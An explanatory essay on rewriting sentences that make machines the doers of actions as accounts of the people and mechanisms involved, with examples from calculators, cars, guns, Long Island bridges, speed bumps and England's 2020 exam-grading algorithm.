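# Restating claims that machines act as claims about people and mechanisms

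## How a claim that a machine acts is restated

People often describe machines in the words they use for one another. A newspaper reports that an algorithm decided who got a university place, a customer complains that a chatbot lied, and an engineer says that the program thinks the file is missing. Some linguists, sociologists and journalists recommend replacing such sentences with a plain account of what the people involved did and what the machine did. Critics of AI companies use this method against the companies' advertising, while others use it against critics who warn of what AI will do.

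An agentive claim is a sentence that makes a technical system the doer of an action, such as "the algorithm decided". Its restatement has two parts. The human part covers who built, configured, instructed, ran or relied on the system, and what they chose. The machine part covers which operation turned which input into which output. The remainder is anything the agentive claim conveyed that the restatement does not. Agentive claims overlap with anthropomorphic language, which gives non-human things human traits such as thought, feeling or intention, but not all agentive claims are anthropomorphic. For example, "The pump drained the cellar" makes a machine the doer without giving it a human trait.

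### What the grammar does

In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed that a typical agent takes part in an event willingly, is aware of what is happening, causes a change in something else, and moves. When a sentence has an active verb and an object, the participant with the most of these properties normally becomes the subject. Readers know this pattern and apply it in reverse, so the subject looks like a willing cause unless they have reason to think otherwise.

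English lets writers make a tool the subject of a sentence. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) gives two sentences about a cancer-detection program: "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI to identify early-stage cancer" and "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors to identify early-stage cancer". Both describe the same doctors, scans and surviving patients, but the second credits the program, rather than the doctors, with saving lives. The verb matters as much as the subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where "says" presents the program as a speaker.

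In *What Makes an Agent an Agent?* (2025), 93 participants rated how strongly the people and instruments in 39 pairs of Italian sentences showed five of Dowty's properties. Only some ratings changed with the instrument's place in the sentence. Others depended on the meaning of the words and on what people know about the world. Readers of "the hammer broke the vase" don't think the hammer had a motive, because they know what a hammer is. Fewer people know how a chatbot works, so grammar may influence readers more in sentences about chatbots, but only experiments on readers can show how much.

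The subject of "break" or "save" only has to be a cause, so the main problem with "Scan AI saved many lives" is that it makes the doctors' role secondary. Verbs such as "decide", "know" and "apologise" need a subject with a mind, so a writer who restates a claim that uses one of them about a machine also has to find out what the machine did that prompted the word.

### The procedure

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen give the clearest current statement of the method in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They object to words for thinking and feeling ("understand", "reasoning", even "ignore", since only something that can pay attention can ignore), to phrasing that presents the system as the one in control ("ChatGPT helps the students"), and to verbs of communication ("told", "lied"). They quote the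 computer scientist Drew McDermott, who made the same complaint in 1976 about programmers who named a main loop "UNDERSTAND". They recommend describing a system by what people use it to do, often with the input and output spelled out, and asking what a model is "good for" instead of saying what it is "good at".

Changing "good at" to "good for" is useful because the writer then has to name a purpose and a user, which begins the human part of the restatement. But the change can also lose information. A player who hears that a chess program is good at chess expects to lose to it, but would learn nothing about its strength from hearing that it is good for practising openings. A writer can restore that information with a figure, such as the share of games the program wins against players of a known rating, but has to remember to do so.

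Spelled out as a procedure, the method has five steps:

1. Find the verb, and ask whether it needs only a cause for its subject or somebody with a mind.
2. List the people who built, configured, instructed, ran and relied on the system, and write down what each of them chose.
3. Name the input, the operation and the output.
4. Rewrite the claim. People become the subjects of whatever people did, and the machine stays the subject only of verbs for operations that an observer could check.
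5. Compare the new version with the original, and note what has gone missing.

AI Myths, a website on misconceptions about AI, examines a headline from the magazine Fast Company: "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" Researchers gave a machine-learning system, a program that extracts patterns from examples, survey data on which pictures of streets people found beautiful or ugly. They then used the system to alter pictures of ugly streets to bring them closer to what people found beautiful. The website's short rewrite says that researchers used a computer program "to help design cities", which still overstates what happened, because the program only edited images of streets. A writer who changes only the subject of the sentence, without stating what the program did, will miss this error.

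The rewrite also changes the reader's next question from "Should we let it?" to one about the people who rated the streets. If most of them were young, white and middle-class, planners who used the tool could end up furthering gentrification. Raters are easy to overlook. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, quoted in AI Myths, call this oversight "sociotechnical blindness", meaning blindness to the people and decisions that AI systems could not exist without.

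A restatement that skips steps is incomplete. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, summarises a longer list of substitutions that Inie and Bender published with Zukerman. In one, "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". The students are now the ones acting, but the new sentence omits both the suggestion that ChatGPT helped them and OpenAI, which built it. In another, "the model consumes data" becomes "data is used in setting model weights" (weights are the numbers that developers adjust in training). This removes the metaphor of eating but still leaves out who used the data and whose it was.

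*On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* has the same gap in a passage on face recognition. It replaces "recognizes" with a statement that the system compares detected pixels with a reference set and returns the most probable match. This description of the mechanism is excellent, but it leaves out the people involved, so a reader doesn't learn who assembled the reference set or who acts on the match.

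### A pocket calculator works out 25 × 20

The claim that a pocket calculator works out 25 × 20 is a good test, because people aren't afraid of calculators and they agree on the answer.

Restating the claim that a calculator works out an answer begins with the verb. Said of a person, "works out" suggests that she had a question, followed a rule, and would correct herself if she noticed a slip. The next step is to identify the people involved. Engineers designed a circuit that multiplies, and decided how many digits it would hold and what would happen to the rest. They also chose the order of operations, which is why 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20 on many cheap calculators and 14 on scientific ones. A manufacturer tested the device and sold it. Somebody then had a reason to multiply, such as finding the price of 25 chairs at £20 each, chose multiplication over addition, pressed the keys, and read the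 result as a sum of money. A shopkeeper may have relied on it.

The input is six key presses: 2, 5, ×, 2, 0 and =. A typical circuit holds the digits as patterns of high and low voltage, and multiplies by shifting and adding. It adds nothing for the 0 in 20, then shifts 25 one place to the left to make 250 and adds that twice for the 2. The output is a pattern of display segments in the shape of 500.

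"The calculator worked it out" can be restated as a claim about people and a mechanism. Somebody who needed the price of 25 chairs keyed two numbers into a device that engineers had built to multiply. The circuit produced 500 by shifting and adding, and the customer read it off the display. This version is too long for everyday speech. It also no longer conveys that the customer didn't work out the answer, which matters a lot to a teacher marking homework.

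In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over it. The mechanism has run just as it would in a shop, but nobody wanted to know the product, and nobody takes the 500 as a number of anything. Wittgenstein suggests that signs belong to mathematics only because people also use them outside it, for counting and measuring. *The new ghosts in the machine*, by Brooker, Dutton and Mair, opens with another of his remarks, that if calculating looks like the action of a machine, then the machine is the human being who calculates. The three are ethnomethodologists, sociologists who study the methods by which people make everyday activities intelligible to one another. One way to read the remark is that a clerk who does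 long multiplication by rote has made himself resemble a mechanism, which does not show that the mechanism shares anything with him beyond the routine.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, looked at what users do with a machine's output. One of his examples, from the time of *Artificial Experts* (1990), is 7 ÷ 11 × 11, which equals 7. On a calculator that holds seven decimal places and drops the rest, the division gives 0.6363636, and multiplying that by 11 gives 6.9999996. A user who knows some arithmetic reads this as 7, perhaps without noticing that she has corrected anything. Collins calls such correction repair, and argues that people credit the machine with work they are doing themselves. Many later calculators show 7 because engineers gave them hidden extra digits and a rule for rounding. This weakens the example but hardly affects his argument, because a person still does the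 repair, though it is now a designer who does it once, in advance, for all users.

In *Computers, Minds and Conduct* (1995), Graham Button, Jeff Coulter, John Lee and Wes Sharrock drew the general conclusion that calculating is something people do with a device. The reasoning is that a calculation is right or wrong by a rule, and that one can ask the person who made it for her reasons. A calculator with a faulty chip is broken, and it would be odd to call it careless.

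Brooker and colleagues apply the argument to AI using a short program. It draws random whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and checks each one against a list called "learned_numbers". It adds the number if it is new, skips it if it is not, and stops when the list has 1,000 entries. The program can be described as learning which numbers to avoid, or as storing results and checking new ones against them. Brooker and colleagues accept either description, depending on what the speaker needs it for. In their view, the problem arises when philosophers read a theory of what minds are into the first description. A person who exclaims "why's it doing that now?" at a computer is not committing to such a theory.

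They may be too even-handed here. Someone told that the program learns to avoid numbers would expect repeats to become rarer as it runs. Repeats become more common, because the program always draws from the whole range and fewer and fewer of the numbers are new. A reader can calculate from the plainer description that a run should discard about 5,500 draws on average, and the run that Brooker and colleagues report discarded 5,893.

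An obvious reply to the ethnomethodologists is that "calculate" has acquired a second sense. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and people have long spoken of machines calculating in this way. If so, a device does not calculate in the sense that a clerk does, and nobody who says "the calculator calculates" means that it does. The dispute is then about whether listeners keep the two senses apart when the machine is less familiar than a calculator and the verb is "decide" or "know".

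### Prediction, responsibility and minds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics, which for a calculator means following voltages through the chip. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, and so expects the calculator to give the correct answer without knowing anything about voltages. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them, as people do when they expect a chess program to take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. The design stance takes less work than the physical stance but fails when the device breaks. The intentional stance takes even less work, but one risks crediting the thing with good sense that it lacks. For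 a calculator, the design stance is already so easy that talk of goals adds nothing. Dennett also argued, from patterns in behaviour, that a thing really does have beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, but one can use the stance without accepting this argument.

Descriptions of a machine's parts mostly belong to the design stance, and many claims that a machine acts belong to the intentional stance. Whether to replace one with the other depends on what the writer wants to achieve. Kara Williams and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, object in one sentence of *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026) that describing generative AI in human terms is technically inaccurate, makes the harms worse, and lets large companies control the debate about regulation. All three claims may be true, but no single piece of evidence could establish them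 all.

Restating a claim that a machine acts does not by itself show that the machine has no mind, though many people who restate such claims want to deny that it has one. A physiologist can describe how a person raised her arm, from nerve to muscle, without mentioning her mind, and nobody concludes that she didn't intend to raise it. Denying that machines have minds takes a separate argument about what minds require.

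A separate aim of restating such claims is to make clear which people are responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" makes it less clear who must answer than saying a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how much describing people's actions can add. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and shut it down after 16 hours and nearly 100,000 tweets, many of them hateful. As Brooker and colleagues retell it, Microsoft had built in no filter for such content, and users who noticed that Tay repeated their phrases coordinated to enter the worst they could think of, helped by a function that repeated any statement on request. The usual account, that Tay learned racism from its users, obscures the choices of both groups. Assigning responsibility this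 way doesn't require a view about whether machines have minds, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if the dog wanted to bite.

The remaining aim is to predict behaviour better. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) refers to scholars who associate seeing AI as human-like with inflated expectations, which are bad predictions of what it can do. But naming the makers does not automatically lead to good predictions. *AI's colossal puppet show*, a 2023 Axios commentary, tells readers to stop saying "AI did this" and to picture a puppet, but admits that even developers cannot always connect their intentions with the system's behaviour. A company can still be responsible for a product it does not fully understand, but knowing what the developers intended will not always be enough to predict what the system does. Freire and colleagues suggest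 the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives and constraints. The term keeps the talk of goals, which may help with prediction, and leaves out human-like intentions and moral responsibility.

People who defend human wording also have mixed motives. In *The Ethics of Terminology*, Deroy (2023) asks why institutions keep phrases such as "trustworthy AI" despite criticism. She separates ontological reasons (what the systems are) from legal, communicative and psychological ones. An official might keep "trustworthy" because the public understands it, without having an opinion on whether a machine can deserve trust.

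Because the aims differ, a restatement can achieve one and fail at another, so judging it takes three questions. Does it identify the people and choices that the agentive claim omitted? Does it predict new behaviour as well as the claim does? What does it leave out? For the calculator, the restatement identifies the engineers and the customer, and the choices they made. A person who knows that the circuit drops digits will expect 6.9999996, while a person told only that the calculator "works out" the answer will expect 7. The restatement leaves out little, only the convenience of a short sentence and the information that the customer did not do the sum.

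## "Guns kill people": the dispute about technology before AI

Whether a result is attributed to a person or an object matters more with cars, guns and bridges than with calculators. Historians and philosophers had argued for decades about sentences like "guns kill people", which make the object the doer, before anyone applied the argument to chatbots. Since nobody suspects a bridge of having a mind, these disputes are about causes and responsibility.

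### How "technology" acquired verbs

Leo Marx, a cultural historian at MIT, objected to the word "technology" itself. Marx (2010) explains in *Technology* that the word first meant a field of study. Writers began to use it for machines and know-how around 1900, and this sense became popular only in the 1930s. Marx thinks they needed the new sense because the things they wanted to describe had changed. A spinning jenny is one machine, but a railway is a locomotive plus tracks, stations, signals, a company with a lot of capital, engineers, trained crews who work day and night, and rules that fix the width of the track. "Technology" covers all of this, but people who hear the word usually picture the locomotive.

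Marx calls this reification, the philosopher Georg Lukács's term for treating a human activity as if it were a thing. Writers can then make the activity the subject of a verb. His example is the stock claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and "set off the Great Migration" of black farm workers to northern cities. He objects that the claim diverts attention from the economic and political relations behind the upheaval, including who owned the machines and decided how to use them.

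Asking who did what also shows that the mechanical cotton picker did not start the Great Migration, a point Marx does not mention. The migration began in the 1910s, and manufacturers sold few of the machines until the 1940s. Landowners who bought them may have hastened later departures, but black workers had already been leaving for thirty years because of low pay, segregation and violence in the South and jobs in northern factories.

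Even Marx finds the habit hard to break. A few lines after writing that technology "makes nothing happen", he describes "the technological" as relieving citizens of the duty to make decisions. His evidence is also limited. What he calls an unscientific survey collected headlines such as "What Technology Is Doing to Us". These show that people write this way, but not that readers forget about the owners as a result.

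### "The car changed the city"

Marx objects to sentences of the form "The car changed the city", though this one is roughly true. The subject of "changed" only needs to be a cause, so most of the work in restating the sentence is listing the people involved. Marx's own list for "automotive technology" includes assembly lines, engineers, stockholders, dealers, road builders, steelmakers and perhaps the oil industry, and he asks where anyone could draw the boundary.

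In a typical American city after 1945, carmakers sold cars that many households could afford. Congress voted in 1956 to pay 90 per cent of the cost of interstate highways, and state engineers chose the routes. Developers bought cheap farmland, and councils zoned it for detached houses and required shops to provide parking. Families bought the houses and drove to work, and transit companies closed tram lines as passengers left.

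The machine part is an engine that burns fuel to turn wheels, so it can carry a few people along any paved road at any hour. Someone willing to travel half an hour to work can live 2.5 kilometres away if she walks at 5 kilometres an hour, and 20 kilometres away if she drives at 40. The area within reach grows with the square of the distance, so the driver has 64 times as much land to choose from.

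The claim can then be restated to say that carmakers sold households a machine that put far more land within half an hour of work, governments paid for the roads, developers and councils filled the land with houses that were hard to reach without a car, and families moved in. This version names the people and also leads to better predictions. Amsterdam and Houston got the same machine, but from the 1970s Dutch campaigners persuaded councils to take road space away from cars, and the two cities look very different. Someone who believes that cars change cities would expect the same car to have much the same effect in both.

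The restatement loses the sense that no one person decided the result. Nobody voted for a city where it is hard to buy groceries without a car. Each family that moved out left the tram a little emptier and made the suburban shops a little more profitable, which gave the next family a reason to follow. Market pressure on firms can build up in the same way. A list of who did what leaves out how some people's choices narrowed other people's, so a writer has to add that history.

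### A person with a gun

Americans who want to restrict gun sales use the slogan "Guns kill people." The National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes them, replies that guns don't kill people, people kill people. This reply leaves out the gun's mechanism, and the only person it describes as acting is the shooter, so it only looks like a restatement of the slogan.

*Tech Isn't Neutral* (2012), a Society Pages blog post from the week of the Newtown, Connecticut, school shooting, treats the reply as a version of "technology is neutral", which absolves makers of responsibility for what they designed. The Massachusetts Review's *Guns Kill People* (2014) finds in the reply a theory of causation in which opponents of gun control count only the nearest cause, the person holding the gun.

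The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both slogans. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he set out to "give activity back to objects". He reworked that paper into a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), with the gun dispute as the chapter's opening example. He turns the slogans into two theories, which he admits are caricatures. In one, the gun turns a law-abiding citizen into a killer. In the other, the gun adds only speed, and the person who fires it was already good or bad.

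Latour then describes an angry man who wants to hurt somebody but isn't strong enough, so he picks up a gun. If he does exactly what he intended, the gun was only a tool, as the NRA holds. He may instead be drawn into the use the gun was built for, as the opposing slogan suggests. Latour thinks the man more often acquires a new goal. He wanted only to injure, and now he wants to kill. On this view, the doer is the man and the gun together, which can do and intend things that neither could alone. Latour uses the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that contributes to an action.

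He gives no data, but other people have tested parts of the idea. The criminologist Franklin Zimring found that gun attacks in Chicago in the 1960s killed about five times as often as knife attacks. Many of the attackers did not seem set on killing, so the weapon appears to explain much of the difference. The evidence on intention is weaker. In 1967 the psychologists Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage had a partner give students electric shocks, then let the students shock the partner in return. Angry students gave more shocks when a shotgun and a revolver lay on the table than when badminton rackets did. Researchers who repeated the experiment got mixed results.

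A restatement can include such findings if it adds a comparison. For example, an angry man fired a pistol that a company had made and a dealer had sold him, and his victim died. If he had attacked with only his fists, the victim would probably have lived. "People kill people" leaves out this comparison, which gun policy depends on.

Latour also concludes that the actants must share responsibility. This does not follow, because nobody can question, fine or deter a gun, however much it adds to the chance of death. Elsewhere in the chapter he comes close to Marx when he writes, "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." He reasons that flying takes airports and organisations as well as planes, so he makes an organisation the subject where most people would name a machine.

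### Concrete that outlasts the planner

In Latour's speed bump example, the person who made the decision is no longer there. A university wants drivers to slow down on campus, so its engineers lay a concrete ridge across the road instead of putting up a sign about student safety. Drivers then slow down to protect their suspension rather than the students, but the chancellor sees the same slow cars either way. Latour calls this delegation, and describes the ridge's effect as the past action of somebody long gone that still works on him today.

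Latour tells a similar story about a door in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* The managers of a building can ask visitors to shut it, pay a porter, or fit a hydraulic closer, which stores part of each visitor's push and uses it to pull the door shut. With a closer, the managers pay no wages, but visitors have to push hard, so small children and frail old people struggle with a door that a porter would have held for them. In a note to the essay, the editors add that none of this means machines think as people do or decide how they will act.

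As a restatement of what the speed bump does, "Planners delegated a task to concrete" still implies that the concrete has a mind, because a delegate can accept or refuse a task. More plainly, the chancellor wanted slower traffic, engineers chose the shape of a ridge, a contractor laid it, and the ridge jolts any vehicle that crosses it.

If the ridge is shaped like a single smooth wave of height *h* and length *L*, a wheel that stays on the surface at speed *v* has a peak vertical acceleration of 2π²*hv*²/*L*². For a ridge 10 centimetres high and 3.7 metres long, that is about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity at 15 kilometres an hour and about equal to it at 30. The formula has no term for who is driving or why, so it predicts that ambulances will slow down too. The chancellor did not want this, and a policeman would have avoided it by waving them through.

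So a restatement can include unintended effects, as long as the part about the machine describes what the object does to everything that meets it. If the writer records only what the planners intended, the restatement leaves out the ambulance and the frail visitor.

Lasting effects are harder to restate as claims about people. In *Which politics for which artifacts?*, Latour (2004) describes his apartment building in Paris, where the flat owners use a lift and the students, who live in rooms once used by maids, climb six storeys by a steep back staircase. The architects designed the staircase to keep servants apart from the families they worked for. The servants have gone, and the architects never thought about students, so saying that the architects keep students off the main stairs would wrongly blame them.

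Naming the present owners is more accurate, because they decide who lives in the rooms and on what terms. But Latour points out that undoing the old arrangement would mean taking the house apart stone by stone. The owners have a choice, but the building makes one option very expensive. A writer who lists only current decisions leaves out that expense, unless the writer also says when somebody built the stairs and what it would take to replace them.

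### Low bridges on Long Island

The best-known example in this literature comes from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York State's road and park building, had bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep poor people and black people, who often had no car, away from the beaches and parks that the parkways led to. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

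"Do Politics Have Artefacts?", a 1999 paper by the German sociologist Bernward Joerges, challenged both the facts and the inference. Rules already kept buses and lorries off parkways across the United States, so Moses had ordinary reasons to build low bridges. People without cars could also reach Long Island by train and by other roads. Joerges argued that, in any case, nobody can infer a political purpose from the height of a bridge, because the power of a structure depends on the rules and institutions around it.

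Latour makes a similar objection. He accepts that the plans openly excluded lorries, but regards the inference from this to racial exclusion as a kind of conspiracy theory. He adds that lorries and buses still hit the bridges, and that city departments still argue about how to keep lorries off the parkways.

None of this settles what Moses intended. Caro heard the story from Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's aides. In 2017 the urban historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges and found that those on one of Moses's Long Island parkways averaged more than a foot lower than those on comparable parkways nearby. A general custom of building low bridges doesn't explain that difference. The existing ban on buses doesn't rule out the motive either, because a later government could repeal the ban more easily than it could rebuild the bridges.

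Restating "the bridges kept black people off the beaches" separates claims that need different evidence. Measurements can show whether a bus fits under a bridge. Testimony and documents bear on what Moses wanted. Showing that the bridges made a difference would require figures, which Winner did not give, for how many people would have come by bus if the bridges had been higher and the ban, the fares and any hostility at the beach had stayed the same.

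Latour accuses Winner of treating objects as mere carriers of somebody's plan, but Winner wrote that technology can have political effects without any conspiracy. Another of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. Only large farms could afford to use it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not claim that anyone had planned this.

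### Agency as something people grant

The dispute has returned now that companies sell software they call "agents". In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to things, when they treat them as answerable for what they do. On this view, agency is not a property that a program has more or less of. Grammar can give clues to this. In some languages, speakers may mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", and in Samoan such marking can show whom a speaker regards as an agent.

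Their definition comes from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. It combines flexibility (controlling behaviour, designing it for a purpose, and anticipating how others will react) with accountability (facing praise or blame, and having rights and duties to act). Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of software and robotic agents from the 1990s with this list. All six included control and design, and five included nothing else. The sixth, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studies multi-agent systems, also included anticipation and an element of accountability, the expectation that an agent will return a favour.

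They suggest questions for people who use AI agents. Would you blame the program for a failure, and would blaming it change anything? Can it answer for what it did, when its explanations may have little to do with how it produced the output? Would you give it a present and expect one back? They argue that if these questions sound absurd, the program is not yet an agent in the social sense.

Latour's approach does not satisfy Timaite and Castelle either. In actor-network theory, the school he helped to found, anything that makes a difference counts as an actor. They object that this neglects power and accountability, and cite the sociologist Monica Casper's warning that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from the people who are accountable. They worry about "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by blaming their "agents" for harm. They prefer licensing as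 a remedy, much as California has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars.

This account helps with responsibility but not much with prediction. A program that can run commands may delete a customer's files whether or not anyone treats it as accountable, and knowing that nobody would give it a present doesn't help the customer estimate the risk. It is also uncertain whether blame will shift to the software. Timaite and Castelle themselves mention experimental research suggesting that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable.

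### The choice of which person to name

People who look for a human still have to choose one. Suppose a thirteen-year-old takes his father's loaded pistol from an unlocked drawer and shoots a friend. The boy pulled the trigger. The father left the pistol where a child could find it, a company sold a pistol that a child could fire, and legislators did not make owners lock up their guns. Each of these statements replaces "the gun killed him" with a person and a choice, and each favours a different party.

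The NRA's slogan names the user as the killer, which excuses the manufacturer. New Global Politics' *Why Guns Are More Than Neutral Objects* answers the claim that guns are just tools by pointing out that designers made them for killing, which shifts attention to the maker. Latour noticed that critics of technology tell people to look behind the machine for the humans who made it, just as the NRA tells them to look behind the gun for the human who fired it.

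A speaker can also deny that the gun acts without saying that a person does. After two mass shootings in August 2019, Donald Trump said that mental illness and hatred pull the trigger, not the gun. His statement mentions neither the shooters nor the people who sold them their weapons.

The choice has legal consequences. In 2005 the US Congress protected gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. Families of people killed in the Newtown shooting got around this protection by suing Remington, which made the rifle, over its own decisions about how to advertise it. In 2022 Remington's insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million.

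AI agents involve even more people. One company trains the model, another may connect it to a customer's files, and a user types the instruction. Blame often falls on whoever was operating the machine. Saying "the user did it" can be true and still protect both companies, while a user who asked for something harmful can be excused by saying "the company did it." A fair restatement names the people who designed and sold the system as well as those who used it. Dividing the blame among them requires a further argument about what each knew and could have done differently.

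## "The algorithm decided": England's exam grades in 2020

On 26 August 2020 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, according to PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020). The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Pupils in England usually take A-levels at 18, and universities use the results to choose students. Exam boards calculated the 2020 A-level grades using a method that Ofqual, the exams regulator, had designed. Johnson had earlier said that these grades would be "robust" and "dependable", as The London Economic pointed out, but the government had abandoned them by the time he spoke at the school.

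"Derailed" implies only that the algorithm was a cause, but "mutant" suggests that the method had turned into something its designers never made, though Johnson may only have meant that it was faulty. The House of Commons Education Committee had asked Ofqual in July to publish the method immediately. Ofqual published the details on 13 August, A-level results day, in a report of more than 300 pages, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The method had not mutated, since the boards applied a fixed series of arithmetical steps. Where results in some subjects came out unusually high, Ofqual wrote that the approach was "operating as intended".

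### From a school's record to a pupil's grade

Schools sent the exam boards a grade and a rank for each pupil in each subject. The grade was the one teachers thought the pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and the rank was the pupil's place among everyone at the school taking the subject.

The boards started from the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years. In Ofqual's worked example, 6 of a school's 89 past pupils had got an A*, the top grade, which is 6.7 per cent. The boards then checked whether this year's pupils had done better than those 89 in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. They sorted pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE grade, and counted how often past pupils in each band had gone on to get each A-level grade. In the table that Ofqual gives as an illustration, 36.1 per cent of the top band got an A*, 9.2 per cent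 of the second and 0.5 per cent of the fifth. Applying these rates to a school's past pupils and to its present ones gives two forecasts, and the difference between them moves the school's past share up or down:

*P*ₖⱼ = *c*ₖⱼ + *r*ⱼ(*q*ₖⱼ − *p*ₖⱼ)

Here *j* is the school and *k* is the grade, and:

- *P*ₖⱼ is the predicted share of this year's pupils with grade *k* or better;
- *c*ₖⱼ is the share of the school's past pupils who got grade *k* or better;
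- *q*ₖⱼ is the share that the national rates forecast for this year's pupils;
- *p*ₖⱼ is the share that the same rates forecast for the past pupils;
- *r*ⱼ is the proportion of pupils with a GCSE record, among past pupils or present ones, whichever is lower.

In the worked example, the predicted share of A* grades is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9 per cent.

The boards then went down the teachers' ranking and gave each pupil a provisional grade. The pupil in place *ρ* in a class of *n* got the highest grade for which (*ρ* − 0.5)/*n* was no more than the predicted share, so the first three pupils in the example's class of 35 got an A*. The boards next turned each pupil's position into marks, with 100 marks to a grade, and moved the national cut-offs to bring the national results in each subject close to a forecast. Small shifts in the cut-offs changed only the grades of pupils near a boundary.

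The teachers' own estimates appear nowhere in these steps. In a class of ordinary size, only their ranking counted.

### Twenty candidates and no top grade

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils a year for biology and has had no A* in three years, so *c* is 0. If this year's class has the same spread of GCSE results as the earlier ones, *q* equals *p* and the predicted share of A* grades is also 0. The best pupil is in place 1, and (1 − 0.5)/20 is 2.5 per cent, so she can't get an A* at this stage unless the predicted share is at least that high.

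Outstanding GCSEs would not be enough to get her an A*. If she is in the top national band and replaces a pupil in the fifth band in an otherwise unchanged class, Ofqual's illustrative table raises the class's forecast share of A*s by (36.1 − 0.5)/20, or 1.8 percentage points. Even if every pupil has a GCSE record, the forecast share is only 1.8 per cent, and she gets an A at best. With a second such pupil in the class, the share would be 3.6 per cent, and the pupil the teachers ranked first would get an A*. Her grade therefore depends on a classmate's GCSE results from two years earlier.

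If the calculation predicted an A or better for a fifth of the class, it would put her on about 596 marks, below the provisional A* line of 600. She could then get an A* only if the boards lowered that line for the whole country in the national adjustment.

A pupil in a very small class faced no such limit. Ofqual reasoned that a handful of past results is a poor guide to the next ones, so it gave teachers' estimates more weight for small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean *H* = 2/(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ is the number of pupils this year and *n*₂ is the number over the past years combined. If *H* was below 5, the boards used only the teachers' estimates. If it was above 15, they used only the formula. In between, they combined the two, with a weight of (15 − *H*)/10 on the estimates.

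For the school with 20 pupils this year and 60 before, *H* is 30, so the teachers' estimates had no weight. A school that entered three pupils a year had an *H* of 4.5. If its teachers estimated an A*, the pupil got one, even if nobody there had ever got one.

### Who chose what

Ministers made the first choice, which was to cancel exams. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told the Education Committee in September 2020 that Ofqual had first advised holding exams with pupils spaced apart, and that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had cancelled them without consulting it further. On 31 March, Williamson wrote to Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, asking for grades with "a similar profile to that in previous years" (*Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, 2020).

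Meeting that request required people to lower many grades, whatever formula they used to bring the 2020 results close to those of 2019. In 2019, 25.2 per cent of A-level entries earned an A or A*, but in 2020 teachers estimated those grades for 37.7 per cent.

The request left Ofqual some freedom, since Williamson asked for similar grades only "as far as is possible". In April, a second *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (Williamson, 2020) described the direction as one to "have regard to" government policy, and Ofqual (2020) replied that it would consult on how to make schools' grades consistent. Williamson decided roughly how many high grades there would be and left Ofqual to work out who would get them.

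Ofqual considered lowering all schools' estimates by the same amount, but this would have rewarded schools whose teachers had been generous. It also considered predicting each pupil's grade from their own earlier results, but rejected this as close to profiling. It settled on the school's record because research suggested that teachers rank their pupils well but tend to estimate too high. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had estimated what pupils would get on a good day. But the school's record contained no information about what any current pupil had learnt in the subject.

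Ofqual also chose not to project a school's recent improvement forwards, on the evidence that only 0.8 per cent of schools and colleges had improved their GCSE results by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. This was sensible for most schools, but it disadvantaged pupils at schools that really were improving. Ofqual's checks found no sign that the method added bias against any group of pupils. That doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, because a method that carries a school's past results forward also carries forward the effects of whatever had lowered them.

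Ofqual tested the method by predicting the 2019 results from those of earlier years. Excluding the smallest classes, more than 90 per cent of predictions in 51 of 55 A-level subjects were within one grade of the actual result. But Ofqual took the ranking for these tests from the pupils' actual exam marks, which no teacher could have known in 2020. A pupil can also lose a university place over one grade. The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the grading models in 2021 and found that officials had not fully explained how uncertain the results were.

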